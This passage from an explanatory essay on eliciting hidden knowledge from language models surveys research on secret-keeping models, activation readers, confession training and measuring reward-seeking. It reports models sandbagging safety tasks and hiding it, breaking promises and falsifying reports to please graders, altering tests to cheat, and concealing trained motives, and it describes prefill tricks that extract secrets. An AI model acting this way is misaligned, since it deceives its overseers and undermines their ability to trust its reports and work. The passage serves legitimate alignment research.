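The most effective methods worked with the model's text rather than its internals. The auditor could start the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence, or have it write the user's next line instead of its own. Such methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender. They worked poorly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

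Reading the activations usually improved the auditor's guesses too, but by less, partly because a model can refuse to name its secret word without the word appearing anywhere in its computation. The results also depended on details of the training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of the models without mixing in ordinary conversation, and the secrets left such strong traces that reading the activations looked unrealistically effective on the word game.

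These tricks work because the model learned to keep its secret only when it speaks as an assistant, so it can reveal the secret when it speaks as someone else. A human simulator would be harder to catch this way because it has no rule against telling the truth that the tricks could bypass. If someone started its reply with "The diamond is really", the most likely ending might still be whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Cywiński and colleagues also caution that secrets acquired during long, complex training may be spread more widely through a model than ones added in a single short run.

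### Models that describe another model's activations

Researchers can train one model to read another's activations and answer questions in words, which avoids building a new probe for every question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did this in *Activation Oracles* (2025), using about a million training examples whose answers they knew. They trained the oracle to answer questions about instructions the other model had received, judge whether a statement was true, and, in many of the examples, reconstruct the words before or after the ones the activations came from.

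They then tried the oracles on models with planted secrets like those just described. They had not trained any of the oracles on activations from a model with a secret. When asked a single direct question, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On the coded instructions it scored 59%, against 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

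That is transfer in the sense of the 2020 definition, from questions with known answers to facts that appear nowhere in the text. But the original problem now applies to the oracle, because it is also a model trained on checkable answers. People who ask it something they can't check have to trust it just as they would have had to trust the first model. The advantage is that the oracle may have less incentive to please anyone.

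Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train such a reader without known answers. They use two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short description in English. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn from how close the rebuilt version is to the original, which the researchers measure as

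1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions included information they expected to find, such as a user's occupation that anyone could infer from the conversation. The descriptions generally became more informative during training, but they also contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat. One description referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that appeared at several points in the text was more likely to be true than one that appeared once.

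People can catch the white jacket error by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way, and this is the kind of claim they want the method for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They said that its true belief was unobservable.

The researchers changed things that ought to affect the model's belief that it was being tested, and watched whether the descriptions changed too. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests tended to reduce signs of suspicion. Adding a pattern of activations associated with being tested increased those signs, and subtracting it reduced them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular programming test and in fewer than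 1% of ordinary conversations, although the model almost never mentioned suspicion in either.

A careful person might study Alice's thoughts this way, by arranging situations and seeing whether a theory about her keeps predicting the result. The method gives the descriptions real support, but it can't establish that the model held the belief on 26% of the problems, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the figure only for comparisons. On one test the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers had read only fifty points in a long answer.

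Another trial had a definite right answer. The researchers used a model that others had trained on documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind these habits. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the new descriptions but without access to the training documents, and in fewer than 3% with other tools. The improvement is large, but the auditor still usually failed to find a motive that someone had installed deliberately.

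### What the descriptions add to the text

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. They chose three facts a model might infer because doing so helps it predict the next word: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. The datasets recorded the right answers.

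They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, either the text or four to eight descriptions of its own activations while it read the text. They asked about each fact in 32 ways. With nearly every wording, the model did better from the descriptions than from the text. It had apparently inferred something about the writer that it couldn't report when asked directly.

This may be the closest of these experiments to Christiano's original idea, since the small model developed the knowledge naturally and only what he called the last mile was missing. It also shows that whether knowledge counts as latent depends on what other models the trainer can use. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, answered much more accurately from the text alone, so a trainer with such an assistant would not have needed to look inside the small model, at least for these facts.

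Every measure improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions kept getting better for rebuilding activations but worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. The score rewards whatever helps to rebuild an activation, and copying parts of the text may help more than naming the period.

Bazzani and Mossing also had an AI judge reward claims in the descriptions that it could verify and penalise ones it could show to be false. This made the verifiable claims considerably more accurate. Too much of this training made the descriptions vague and hedged, so they used it only briefly at the end. The judge could assess claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning. This again raises the question of whether honesty about the text transfers to honesty about the reasoning.

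There is some evidence that the kind of fact people are after matters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of why a model behaved as it did. The researchers proposed that some feature of a prompt had caused a behaviour, then removed that feature and ran the model again to see whether the explanation was right. Predictors that could read the activations did no better than one that saw only the conversation, even after the researchers had another AI spend a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

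The descriptions often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The predictor mostly had to guess the connection from the two ideas appearing near each other. The same kinds of tools clearly did help with models that researchers had specially trained to hide something. Success with those models may therefore be weaker evidence about ordinary models than it seems, which is a reason for caution about most of the numbers above.

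A possible explanation is that activations hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this after a similarly disappointing result. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor their improved methods made the descriptions better at revealing whether it had.

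### Training models to own up

The most direct approach is to train a model to report its own misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews several attempts. In one, OpenAI had models write a separate "confession" after each answer and rewarded the confession's honesty regardless of the answer's quality, so admitting to a shortcut didn't reduce the model's reward. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

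Another project trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden harmful goals, which the training had not covered. This transfer is striking because admitting to a wrong date seems very different from admitting to a hidden goal. But the models could put both into words, and the researchers could confirm both because they had an answer key for the questions and had supplied the goals themselves. Nobody has tested whether the habit extends to things that no one can confirm, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

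*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter into a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the main model works and switched on afterwards to comment on what it did. Training the reporter therefore can't make the main model worse at its job or teach it to hide things better. The arrangement resembles the reporter and predictor in the vault, and it has the same difficulty, because the reporter learns from cases in which people already know what happened.

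Without such training, models may not disclose what they have done. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it when asked. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding work was described as safety research, compared with about 16% when matched work was described as capabilities research, and that the model didn't mention it was doing worse.

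### Answering for the grader

This leaves open whether training tends to produce models that give truthful answers or ones that give the answers graders want to hear. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change only what a model believes about its grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wrote two sets of fake memos, articles and training manuals, with thousands of documents in all. One set described a world in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on finishing the task at any cost. They trained a copy of the same model on each set and compared how the copies behaved.

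The documents give the grader and the leadership opposing wishes so that the model has to side with one of them. In early trials, the researchers described the wishes of only one party, and the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. A model that wrote its code in the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to serve its users, because it assumed they wanted that style too.

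In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The researchers tried this on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results. The run included no safety training. The table gives the share of trials in which each version broke its promise:

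| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Percentages understate such differences near 0 or 100, so Højmark and colleagues mostly compared odds. The odds that the late version would break a promise were about 6.7 to 1 under the first set of documents and about 1 to 10 under the second, a ratio of roughly 68. The ratio for the early version was about 2. The late version also became much more likely than the early one to falsify a report when it believed the grader would reward this.

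The promise-breaking is easy to observe, but the motives behind it are harder to identify, so the researchers first tried the method on models whose motives they had trained in. One model aimed to please graders, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tests. The researchers attributed this to that model's training, since the original model had already favoured the grader.

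They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems until it learned to cheat by altering the tests. When the documents reversed the grader's preference on a point of coding style, the original model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86. None of the documents mentioned its method of cheating, so the model seems to have learned something more general about graders.

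These results make the human simulator seem less hypothetical. A rule of the form "do what the grader rewards" grew stronger during training, as the 2020 essay would lead one to expect of a capable model that understands its trainers. But the evidence comes from only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. In the early version, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they kept mentioning honesty.

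The experiments also concern what models do, and a model might chase rewards in its actions while answering factual questions truthfully. But the method may understate the problem in future models. Some models reasoned that a stated preference was a trap and chose the option that would look good to whoever had set it. A model clever enough to notice that someone had altered its beliefs could also choose the option that would look good.

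### Allowing for what the evaluator believed

If graders are sometimes wrong in ways that people can describe, we may be able to correct for this before the model learns from their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this is possible in theory. It starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from a video, and some gave high marks when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the hand learned to look as if it was grasping.

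The feedback still showed that people like it when the hand grasps the ball, which is what they thought they were seeing. Someone who knew what the raters believed could attribute the high rating to grasping rather than hovering.

Lang and Forré assume that a person judges behaviour by its features, and that each feature ω has a fixed value R(ω). The true worth of a piece of behaviour is the sum of its features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The person's score uses the same values but multiplies them by how strongly the person *believes* each feature is present:

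score = Σ (believed strength of ω) × R(ω)

Suppose a person thinks the hand in one video grasps the ball, and gives the video 5. They think the hand in a second video grasps the ball and knocks over a cup, and they give that video 3. Grasping the ball is then worth 5 and knocking over the cup is worth −2. If the hand in the second video knocked over the cup but only hovered instead of grasping the ball, its behaviour was worth −2, but ordinary training would have rewarded it with 3.

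The calculation works because the two videos produced different combinations of beliefs. If the person had thought in every video that the hand grasped the ball and knocked over the cup, we could have worked out only that the two together are worth 3, and grasping alone might be worth 5 or 50. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across all the videos are varied enough to determine the value of every combination of features that can occur.

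In the vault example, people who have seen and disliked some obvious fakes would already have shown that they don't want fakes. When a perfect fake fools them, their high score should count as evidence that they want the diamond kept safe, not that they want it swapped. Friedl and colleagues proved that predictable mistakes in feedback push the highest-scoring agents towards dishonesty. A correction like this would remove that pressure for any mistake that the model of the evaluator's beliefs captures accurately.

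The assumption that somebody has such a model is very strong, and nobody has a complete list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a rougher model is enough if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true one could. This holds, for instance, when a linear formula translates the rougher model's features into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs. They suggest building the rougher model from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tried it.

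Their theory also assumes that someone knows which features a behaviour really has. A correction can establish that the vault's owner would hate a swap and believed there hadn't been one. But to apply the correction, the trainers would still have to find out that the diamond was gone.
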